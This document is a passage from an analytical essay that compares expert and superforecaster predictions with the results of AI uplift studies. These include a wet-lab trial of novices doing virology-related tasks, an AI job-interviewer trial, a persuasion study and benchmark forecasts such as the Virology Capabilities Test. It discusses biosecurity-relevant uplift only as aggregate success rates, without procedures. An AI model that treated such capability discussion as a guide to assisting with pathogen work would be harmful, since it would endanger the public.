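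Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, which uses the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that contains the effect with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) For completing the three core tasks, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These are probably the best available estimates of the effect, but Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis before the trial and added it because so few people had succeeded.

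They also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, the AI arm had a higher completion rate than the other arm. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they seem because they are far from independent. Nobody can complete a late step without completing the earlier ones, so an arm that gets ahead at the start of a task will tend to stay ahead.

### What the forecasters predicted

In August 2025, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the resulting survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what percentage of novices in each arm would complete the core tasks. Because they forecast each arm separately, it is possible to tell whether they misjudged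 the novices or the AI.

The table gives the median forecasts. The differences and ratios are calculated from the medians.

| | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.33 |
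| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | +20 points | 2.0 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The full sample expected about 9 people to succeed in the control arm and 21 in the AI arm, and the virologists expected 23 and 31. In the trial, 5 people succeeded in the control arm and 4 in the AI arm.

Chance could account for some of the error in the control arm. Calculated with a standard formula, the 95% interval for that arm's success rate is about 3% to 15%, which includes both the superforecasters' 8% and the full sample's 12%. Only the virologists were clearly wrong about this arm. For the AI arm, the interval is about 2% to 13%, and every median forecast lies above it. Even the superforecasters' 16% is hard to reconcile with the result, because if that were the true rate, a trial of this size would produce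 four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

Dropouts explain little of the gap between the forecasts and the results. Among participants who kept attending, the success rates rise to 7.8% in the control arm and 6.3% in the AI arm. Hong and colleagues also lowered the pass mark for producing a virus after the trial, before they knew who had been in which arm, because the original mark was too strict for the amount of material participants had received. Lowering the pass mark can only raise success rates, so the change can't explain why they fell short of the forecasts.

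### Percentage points and risk ratios

The forecasters' error about the AI's effect looks larger in percentage points than as a risk ratio. The full sample forecast a gain of 15 percentage points, the virologists 10 and the superforecasters 8, all above the upper limit of the trial's interval, 6.9. As a risk ratio, the full sample's forecast was 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, as are all the other ratios in the table.

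The two scales give different results partly because forecasting too many successes in the control arm inflates the difference but not the ratio. If the full sample had known that 6.6% of the control arm would succeed and had still expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, they would have forecast 14.8% for the AI arm, a gain of about 8 points instead of 15. Of their error of about 16 points, roughly 7 came from overestimating novices without AI, and the other 9 or 10 from overestimating how much AI would help.

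By the same calculation, the superforecasters missed the difference by about 9 points, and all but 1 or 2 of those came from their ratio. They were nearly right about unaided novices but wrong about how much AI would help. The virologists missed by about 11 points, nearly 8 of which came from their forecast for the control arm, so most of their error was about how novices would do without AI.

The trial's interval is so wide that it would include even a forecast that AI would halve the success rate, so a forecast ratio that falls inside it is only weakly supported. Nine successes are too few to rule out a doubling. The forecasts for the AI arm are a stricter test, and all the median forecasts for that arm failed it.

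The virologists' ratio of 1.33 is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, and closer still to the 1.32 for the three core tasks. So the group whose forecasts of the success rates were furthest off may have forecast the effect of AI most accurately. But the credible intervals around both pooled estimates also include 2.0 and 2.25, so the trial can't show that the virologists' ratio was better than anyone else's. The 1.42 is also for a typical single task, whereas the virologists were forecasting success at all three core tasks, and gains on single tasks can compound. If AI multiplied a novice's chance of success by 1.42 on each of three unrelated tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9.

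Another problem is that the forecast ratios are ratios of medians, which may not equal the median of the individual forecasters' ratios, as an example with three invented forecasters shows.

| | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5% | 20% | +15 points | 4.0 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 15% | +5 points | 1.5 |
| Forecaster C | 40% | 44% | +4 points | 1.1 |
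| Median of the column | 10% | 20% | +5 points | 1.5 |

Dividing the median for the AI arm by the median for the control arm gives 2.0, but the median forecaster expects a ratio of only 1.5. Subtracting the medians gives a gain of 10 points, but the median forecaster expects 5. The two medians come from different people, so there may be no one in the group who expects the effect they imply. The real survey may have a similar problem. The virologists' medians imply a gain of 10 points, and adding the biosecurity experts doubles it to 20, even though neither of the biosecurity experts' own medians was higher than the virologists'. The figures of 2.25 and 1.33 are therefore rough guides to what these groups expected of AI, while the forecasts for each arm don't have this weakness.

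### Did the superforecasters do better?

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the result in both arms. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more than knowledge of the field for predicting a trial's result, though they add that one noisy result isn't enough to show this.

The groups were small, and the differences between them fall short of the usual standard of evidence, a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Parry and colleagues used t-tests to compare the groups' average forecasts. The strongest result was for the virologists, whose forecasts for the AI arm were higher than everyone else's, with a p-value of 0.065. The same comparison for the control arm gave 0.179. Comparing the superforecasters with all the other experts gave p-values of 0.239 for the AI arm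 and 0.727 for the control arm.

The median forecast was 8% among superforecasters and 20% among experts, but the two groups' means may have been almost the same. The p-value of 0.727 comes from a t-test, which compares means, and a few very high forecasts could have brought the superforecasters' mean close to the experts'. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, that p-value would correspond to means only about 2 points apart.

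Medians are less sensitive to a few extreme answers, and Parry and colleagues used a bootstrap to check how much the medians depended on who happened to be in the survey. They repeatedly drew new samples from the actual forecasters, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians for both arms, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems a little generous because it may have changed in almost a quarter of the samples, though keeping three groups in the same order for two separate forecasts is a demanding test.

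Scoring each person gives better evidence. Parry and colleagues scored the forecasts on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards narrow, accurate ranges. The 15 people with the best scores, the top fifth, were 10 superforecasters, 5 biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the expected numbers would be about 6 superforecasters and 3 virologists. The chance of getting at least 10 superforecasters would be just under 2%, as would the chance of getting no virologists. Parry and colleagues admit that the top-fifth cut-off was arbitrary, so these probabilities are approximate.

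The superforecasters probably did forecast this trial better, but it is much less certain that they would do better on the next one. Success rates were low in both arms, so anyone who tends to give low numbers would have looked accurate on every question about success rates. If 30% of the novices had succeeded, the virologists might have looked more accurate in the same survey. Several trials with different kinds of results are needed to distinguish skill from a tendency to forecast low.

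### The power calculation as a forecast

Before the trial began, Active Site made its own forecast in the power calculation that set the number of participants. Hong and colleagues used simulations based on pilot work and assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of 2.15. That gain is larger than any in the forecasters' table.

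Both totals came from assumptions about the separate tasks, which can now be compared with the results.

| | Assumed, control arm | Assumed, AI arm | Observed, control arm | Observed, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Joining DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, multiplying the assumed rates would give an overall success rate of 13% for the control arm and 31% for the AI arm. Hong and colleagues expected people who were good at growing cells to be good at producing a virus too, which raises the overall rates to 18.8% and 40.4%.

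Most of the forecast error came from the task of joining DNA. The planners expected AI to raise success at this task by 27 points, more than at any other, but the AI arm's success rate was 3 points lower than that of the arm without AI. Producing a virus was also much harder than they assumed, partly because participants couldn't start on it until they had succeeded at growing cells. Hong and colleagues say the work was considerably harder for novices than their pilot testing and the experts they consulted had suggested.

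Growing cells is the exception. Hong and colleagues report that far more people managed it without AI than they had anticipated. They had thought it would be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up from a mentor at the bench. Yet their power calculation assumed that 53% of the control arm would succeed, close to the 55% they observed. They were further off for the AI arm, where they assumed 58% and observed 69%. AI seems to have helped most with this task, although they had expected it to help least here. They had forecast a gain of 5 points and measured almost 14, though the interval is wide enough to include 5.

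Under the assumed success rates, about 75 people in each arm would have given the trial 90% power, and Active Site recruited almost exactly that many. With the real success rates, the trial was much less sensitive. Hong and colleagues describe this using an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, an odds ratio of 2 means that about 12% succeed with it. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which means that about 17% succeed with AI.

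The planners' assumptions imply an odds ratio of about 2.9. Even if AI had helped that much, their error about the control arm would have cut the trial's power from 90% to a little over 70%. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. Its result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large effect, but little evidence for or against a modest one.

The same power calculation, run with the superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16%, gives the trial roughly a 45% chance of detecting that gap with about 75 people in each arm. A 90% chance would have required about 280 people per arm. These forecasts could not have informed the trial's size, because the institute collected them after Active Site had recruited its participants. A survey before recruitment looks cheap next to the trial, which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to a METR post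 by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial.

### Why AI helped less than expected

The forecasters had some reason to expect a lot from the models. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on the VCT. But experts wrote those questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason high test scores did not lead to laboratory success.

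The records of what participants asked the models fit this explanation. People easily got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but joining DNA required the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, which they often got wrong. Participants in the AI arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm did, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, another senior author, says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

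Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much this had mattered. They concentrated on choosing the pieces to join, a part of the DNA task that participants did entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as requesting the right ones, but many had requested several wrong pieces as well. The count therefore made some failures at the computer step look like failures at the bench. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another 4 had the right pieces but an unsuitable method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did.

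About half of the novices who tried the DNA task went wrong before their manual skill could matter, so the trial does not prove that they lack the skill for laboratory work. The planners expected AI to help most with this task, and forecasters may well have reasoned the same way, because choosing pieces on a screen looks like work a chatbot does well. If so, they were wrong about the models of mid-2025, and not only about how far written advice can replace practice.

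The reanalysis explains only part of the result. People who had chosen wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The control arm, which had no models to mislead it, did about as badly at joining DNA, so bad advice better explains why AI failed to raise success than why success was so low to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They think a new trial could therefore find more uplift. As with the coding forecasts, some of the predictions may prove more accurate for a later year than for the one they were about.

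The way participants used AI may also have lowered the result. Righetti points out that a trial like this measures both what a model can do and how well people use it, which many are slow to learn. In the AI arm, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. These comparisons are weak evidence because participants chose how much to use AI, and those whose cells kept dying may have used it more because they had more to ask about.

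### How the participants' beliefs changed

In the second and eighth weeks, Active Site also asked the novices how AI affected their chance of success, their speed and the number of attempts they would need. Participants in the AI arm said how much the models were helping them, and those in the control arm said how much models would have helped. The second-week answers are not strictly forecasts, because the work had already begun.

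Over those six weeks, participants in the AI arm lost confidence in the models, while those in the control arm, who had no access to them, gained confidence. The two arms had started with similar opinions, averaging 3.8 out of 5 in the AI arm and 4.0 in the control arm on a general questionnaire about the usefulness of chatbots. Frustration and effort were similar in both arms throughout the study, so Hong and colleagues think the loss of confidence came from the models' shortcomings rather than the difficulty of the work.

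In the coding trial, developers who had worked more slowly with AI still believed afterward that it had saved them time, whereas the novices became more sceptical of AI as they used it. One possible reason is that failure is easier to see in a laboratory. A programmer who loses an hour to a bad suggestion usually still finishes the task, but a novice whose cells have died or whose DNA has the wrong sequence knows at once that something was wrong with the plan, which often came from a chatbot.

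The novices' later beliefs may still have been wrong. People in the AI arm could see their own failures but not the control arm's. Their confidence in AI fell even though its measured effect on growing cells was positive, and they were probably doing better at that task than they would have without it. The control arm had eight weeks of difficulties and could easily imagine that AI, which they weren't allowed to use, would have solved them. In the exit survey, both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI arm rated it above every AI model.

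## Trials in other fields that recorded forecasts

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in both the coding trial and the wet-lab trial. Few researchers in other fields have collected forecasts of their AI trials, and a 2025 hiring trial seems to be the only one with both forecasts and results published. The professional recruiters who made those forecasts underestimated how much AI would help.

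The hiring trial also had AI do a job that a person would otherwise have done, whereas the programmers and the novices used AI to help with their own work. An accurate forecast for one kind of trial is little evidence that a forecast for the other will be accurate, because the value of an assistant depends on whether people ask it the right questions and notice its mistakes, which matters much less when the AI works alone.

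### Recruiters' predictions about an AI interviewer

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned 13,557 applicants to a human interviewer and 40,103 to an AI that interviewed them by voice. Another 13,396 could choose between the two, and 78% chose the AI.

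Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, and the AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter then reviewed each interview, along with the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to offer a job.

After the experiment, the company asked its recruiters to predict the results, and 173 of them replied. Of these, 36% expected applicants interviewed by AI to receive job offers at a lower rate, 49% at the same rate and 15% at a higher rate. For retention, 48% expected worse results with AI interviews, 39% the same and 13% better. Most (61%) also expected the AI's interviews to be lower in quality.

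Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.7% received an offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human. The difference is 1.0 percentage point (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6, calculated from the published counts), and the risk ratio is 1.12. Only about 26 of the 173 recruiters had predicted an increase, so as a group they underestimated the AI.

The median recruiter was off by only one percentage point, however, having predicted equal offer rates. On the log scale, that is an error of 0.11, compared with 0.45 for the developers in the coding trial. The recruiters could hardly have noticed such a small effect in their own work, because the median recruiter handled 121 applicants and would have made only about one more offer if AI, rather than humans, had interviewed them all.

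The survey asked recruiters to suppose that 85 of 1,000 applicants received offers after a human interview, and to say how many would have received one after an AI interview. The trial's risk ratio implies about 95. Recruiters who predicted a lower offer rate after AI interviews than after human ones were further off.

### How long the new employees stayed

Jabarian and Henkel also report that the AI raised 30-day retention by 17%, contrary to the recruiters' forecasts. That figure covers everyone assigned to an interview, including the large majority who never received an offer. But in the survey, recruiters forecast how long candidates would stay "across all candidates who eventually received job offers". The published counts allow a comparison for that group and for others.

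| Share still employed after one month | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of everyone assigned | 4.6% | 5.4% | +0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |
| Of those offered a job | 53.1% | 55.6% | +2.5 (−0.7 to 5.8) |
| Of those who started the job | 82.0% | 81.9% | −0.2 (−3.3 to 2.9) |

For people offered a job, the interval includes zero, so the 39% of recruiters who predicted no difference may have been right. For people who started work, there was almost no difference. The AI's advantage in retention came from getting more people into jobs, where they stayed about as often as everyone else. No row gives much support to the 48% who predicted shorter employment, though the data don't rule out a small loss in the second and third.

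Only the first row compares randomly assigned groups. The interviewer affects who receives an offer, so the groups in the other two rows may differ in ways unrelated to AI's effect on retention. They are still the right groups for judging the recruiters' forecasts, because they match the question the recruiters were asked.

In the paper, among everyone who accepted an offer, including some who never started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay at least 30 days. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, mistakenly applies the 6% only to those who accepted an offer and started work.

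The forecast of lower quality is harder to score because the survey did not define quality, and recruiters who predicted it could have meant different things. The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for the human interviewers, and recruiters gave higher interview scores to the applicants it had interviewed. But applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, 7% of its interviews had technical problems, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to speak to an AI.

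### Whether the recruiters were really forecasting

Of the 173 recruiters, 133 had already evaluated AI interviews, and 98 had evaluated applicants in the experiment itself. Those 98 handled 82% of its applicants, so they had made most of the decisions that produced the overall result, although they didn't know what it was. Their answers are therefore more like the developers' after-the-fact estimates than the expert forecasts in the coding and wet-lab trials. Unlike the developers, who had overrated AI, many recruiters underrated it.

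The recruiters also had a personal interest in the answer. The AI was doing part of their job, which may have made them reluctant to rate it highly. But their employer had introduced the AI and was running the survey, which may have led some of them to rate it more highly. The instructions included a promise of confidentiality and the statement "there are no right or wrong answers", although a forecast can be right or wrong. They did not mention any reward for accuracy.

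Recruiters made the offers and knew who had conducted each interview, so they could have produced the increase themselves by applying lower standards to applicants interviewed by AI. They did rely less on the interview and more on the language test for these applicants. But lower standards should have led to worse employees, and those who started work were just as likely to stay. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study. The paper discloses this and states that the company had no role in the analysis.

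### Two surveys on the prediction platform

Two other AI studies collected forecasts through the Social Science Prediction Platform. In the first, *Digital Mental Health*, Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez (2025) asked for predictions of how many women in Mexico would use an AI mental-health app and how much it would help them. The survey closed in September 2025, about six months before the results appeared in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (2026). Among 1,964 women with mild to severe psychological distress, access to the app improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations over six months.

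This comparison would be fairer than the one in the hiring trial, because the researchers publicly asked for predictions before they published the result. It would also concern people using AI for themselves, as in the coding and wet-lab trials. But neither the survey's listing nor the paper's abstract includes the forecasts, so neither shows whether the forecasters expected too much or too little.

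The second survey, *AI sycophancy and decision-making* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), asked whether using AI makes people's decisions more or less polarized. (Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.) Comparing the forecasts with the results would not show whether people overestimate uplift, because polarization is not a measure of performance.

Its payment rule differs from the one in the coding trial. One forecaster in 50 could win a fixed sum if their forecast fell within set bounds of the result. This rewards people for naming the most likely result, which may not be the result they expect on average. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of an effect near zero and a 40% chance of one near 10 points. The average is 4 points, but if the bounds are narrow, an answer of 4 will almost never win, so the best answer is zero. Averaging such answers across forecasters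 could understate the effect the group expects.

AI studies are rare on the platform. Its newsletters have advertised more than 40 surveys since 2024, and the Mexican trial is the only one they describe as a test of an AI tool.

### Studies with no forecast to compare

Eight other studies of AI, several of them prominent, mention no forecast in their abstracts or summaries of results, although some may have collected forecasts and reported them elsewhere. The few published comparisons may therefore be unusual. Researchers have more reason to highlight a forecast that their result contradicts, as Jabarian and Henkel do in their abstract, than one it confirms.

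The largest gap is in persuasion, where AI has done very well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change the views of strangers on British policy in text conversations. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale. The AI moved opinion further than every group of people it faced:

- by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers (95% interval 6.7 to 9.7)
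- by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament (4.1 to 7.1)
- by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters (3.1 to 6.1)
- by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers (4.3 to 7.5).

In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser (11.3 to 18.1).

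Many people might have predicted that the debaters would win, because they had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare. That would make this another case of AI doing better than forecast, but nobody recorded predictions of the result, so this is unknown. The debaters did vote for the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, but they were judging their own strengths rather than predicting how the AI would do.

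Forecasts would have been just as useful for the next stage of the study. The debaters spent another eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (−0.5 to +2.5). Hackenburg and colleagues call it surprising that the improvement was not statistically significant. The result would contradict a forecast of 5 points but not one of 2.

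The AI clearly beat the debaters on its own, but its coaching made little or no measurable difference to them. The coaching result comes from comparing the same debaters before and after, not from a randomized trial. Someone who correctly forecast the AI's victory could easily have expected far too much from the coaching, because how well an AI replaces people can be very different from how well it assists them.

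Any forecast would also have needed to specify when the effect would be measured. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, so a forecast of a 1.5-point lead would have been right at the follow-up but much too low on the day of the conversation.

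In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The average effect on an index of revenue and profit was 0.05 standard deviations (−0.06 to +0.16). Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing worse than the median lost 0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03), while the rest gained an estimated 0.19 (−0.02 to +0.38). A forecast of a small gain for everyone would have matched the average but missed the first group's loss and the second group's larger estimated gain.

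Otis and colleagues compare their average with the gains of roughly 0.5 standard deviations in earlier trials, which fall outside their interval. In one of those trials, Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of 453 professionals for short writing tasks and found that it cut their time by 40%. An earlier result can substitute for a forecast, but it doesn't show what informed people expected. They may well have expected less from business advice, which an entrepreneur still has to carry out, than from a chatbot that writes the text itself. The economists who forecast the coding trial, however, predicted a 39% cut in time, almost the same as Noy and Zhang's result for writing. This may be a coincidence, since nobody has reported how the economists made their forecast.

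*Better Together* (2025) describes two hiring experiments that added an AI interview to the recruitment process, with a report for the human recruiter. Shortlisted candidates then passed the final human interview more often. If these recruiters had made predictions too, those predictions would have helped show whether recruiters are pessimistic about AI in general or mainly about AI that takes over their own task.

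The education trials also cover both roles. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot, which advises human tutors while they teach. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the AI itself wrote the messages to 165 British pupils, while expert tutors supervised and could revise them. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils, those with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered a larger share of them correctly. A forecast that AI would "help" could not be scored against this result unless it specified whether it meant the number of questions attempted or the share answered correctly.

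Neither clinical practice nor law seems to have a trial in which someone recorded a forecast of the result and published it with the result. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that includes trials of software that writes doctors' notes and of models that support clinical decisions, but an expectation about such tools in general is not a forecast of a particular trial. In education, *AI Tutors in Higher Education*, a trial with about 450 undergraduates, has the subtitle "Comparing Expectations to Evidence". The expectations in its abstract, that AI tutors will "revolutionize higher education", are too vague to compare with any measurement.

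## Forecasts of when models would reach a test score

Forecasts of test scores are about what models do by themselves, unlike the forecasts in the coding, wet-lab and hiring trials. Forecasters have often expected too little of models, and in one survey published in July 2025 they were wrong by more than five years. Some forecasts have expected too much. The date a model reaches a threshold also depends on things other than the model, such as how well people do on the same test and how soon someone runs the model on it.

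### The 2025 biorisk survey

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. The survey was mainly about how new AI capabilities would change the risk of an epidemic, but it also covered when models would have those capabilities. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the median respondent thought would not happen until after 2030.

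Williams and colleagues then measured how well teams of virologists do on the test and found that a model had already crossed the threshold. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, identifies the model as OpenAI's o3 and compares the forecasts with model performance as of April 2025. The median forecast was "after 2030", which means January 2031 at the earliest, so it was at least five years and eight months too late.

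### The test and the virologists

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, designed the VCT to measure skill at working out why a virology experiment has failed, which virologists usually learn from colleagues. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio describes how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

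Virologists then answered questions that SecureBio had chosen to fit their areas of expertise. On average they got 22.1% right. o3 got 43.8% on the whole test, but the two figures come from different sets of questions. o3 scored higher than 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

The virologists scored low partly because of how the test works. The answer key for each question is the consensus of a few virologists, which an individual expert often fails to reach. A team can argue its way toward a consensus, so a good team should score higher than its average member. The survey's threshold was therefore probably much harder to reach than a typical virologist's score. Models had beaten the median virologist much earlier, starting with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024.

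The institute reports in its summary that o3 matched the best team, but it doesn't state either score in the text. If o3 did about as well in that comparison as on the whole test, the best team scored roughly 44% or less, at most about twice the individual average.

### Whether models crossed the threshold before or after the survey

The published dates suggest that o3 had not yet matched the best team when the respondents answered, and that they were therefore wrong about the near future rather than the present. Williams and colleagues ran the team study because of what the survey had found, so the survey came first. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 for measuring how a group of experts performs on the VCT. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that models achieved some of the capabilities "in the months after they were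 surveyed".

However, a version of o3 existed before then. OpenAI had published its scores on other tests while forecasters were still answering a separate survey about AI progress in 2025, but nobody had yet compared it with a team of virologists. The model may already have been good enough when at least some of the respondents said such a model was more than five years away.

The respondents also had to guess how well the virologists would do, since nobody had measured a team's score. Guessing too high could have made their dates too late even if they understood the models perfectly. Suppose a respondent expected the best team to score 70%. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the VCT, and o3 scored about 10 points more six months later. At that rate, models would reach 70% around the middle of 2026. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and the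 respondents may not have seen either of them, but the example suggests that overrating the virologists could explain a date after 2030 only if the respondents also expected slow progress.

Many virologists may not have known what the models could do. After the test, SecureBio asked some of its participants whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, yet all of them said they did not currently use these models in their work. SecureBio calls this anecdotal, and the people it asked were not necessarily those in the survey. Unfamiliarity with the models also can't be the whole explanation, because the generalist forecasters expected a long wait too. SecureBio's own staff were surprised to find that models had overtaken individual virologists about a year before the test.

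### How the threshold and the test affect the date

The institute words the survey's threshold slightly differently in its chart and its text. The chart shows forecasts of when AI will "outperform" the best of five teams, while in the text the institute writes that o3 can "match" a group of top virologists. A model with exactly the team's score would meet only the second condition. With models gaining 10 points in six months, this difference probably changes the date by months, not years.

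Recruiting more teams also raises the threshold, even if the virologists are no better. If five teams are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them will on average score about 6 points above the typical team. With twenty teams, the gap would be about 9 points.

The published scores for human experts also vary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio and gives an average human score of 40%, nearly twice the 22.1% on the VCT. A model that scored 35% on both sets would have beaten the average expert only on the VCT. The VCT has also changed. The original had 322 questions, 101 of them without images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 107 of them without images, and gives an expert score of 21.1%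 on those 107. A forecaster who named a date for "the VCT" in early 2025 could hardly have known which version, or which experts, would be used to judge the forecast.

This uncertainty limits how precisely anyone can state how far off a forecast was, but the median forecast was still wrong, because models kept improving after o3 and less advanced ones caught up with the individual experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests an open model that scored no higher on the VCT than other open models, and sometimes lower, but roughly matched the human experts.

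Whether a date forecast looks correct also depends on when someone runs the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in February 2024, but SecureBio didn't discover until about a year later that it could beat the median virologist. A forecast of 2025 would have matched the date of the discovery, even though the model had been released the year before. Testing delays make models seem to reach a score later than they did, so they can hide an underestimate of progress but not create one.

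### The other capabilities in the survey

Williams and colleagues asked experts about thirteen capability scenarios, and most thought the capabilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. Besides the VCT result, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks models have probably reached the threshold for answering long-form questions about creating biological threats. It does not report that any of the other capabilities had arrived by July 2025.

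The survey can't yet show that experts generally date AI capabilities too late. If a forecaster says 2035, an early arrival proves the date wrong immediately, but nobody can tell that the date was too early until 2035 has passed. Every miss found within months of such a survey will therefore be a date that was too late, whatever the forecasters' real tendency. Even good forecasters who gave each of the thirteen capabilities a 10% chance of arriving within the first few months should expect one or two to do so. People whose median date is after 2030 presumably gave much lower chances, so two early arrivals are still evidence against their forecasts. They are weaker evidence than two misses out of two would be, because eleven forecasts remain open.

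Some of the remaining thresholds will be hard to judge. In two scenarios, AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. "Enables" can mean that this share succeeds with AI, or that this share succeeds only because of AI. In the wet-lab trial, 18% of novices with AI produced a harmless virus, as did 12% of those without it. A 10% threshold for that virus would have been met on the first reading but not on the second, because the difference was 6 percentage points.

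### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters had already underestimated models' test scores three years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to Williams's account of the biology questions, participants first forecast alone and then discussed their forecasts in teams, which wrote up the best arguments for higher and lower numbers. Participants made their last changes at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

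By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes on four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
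| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

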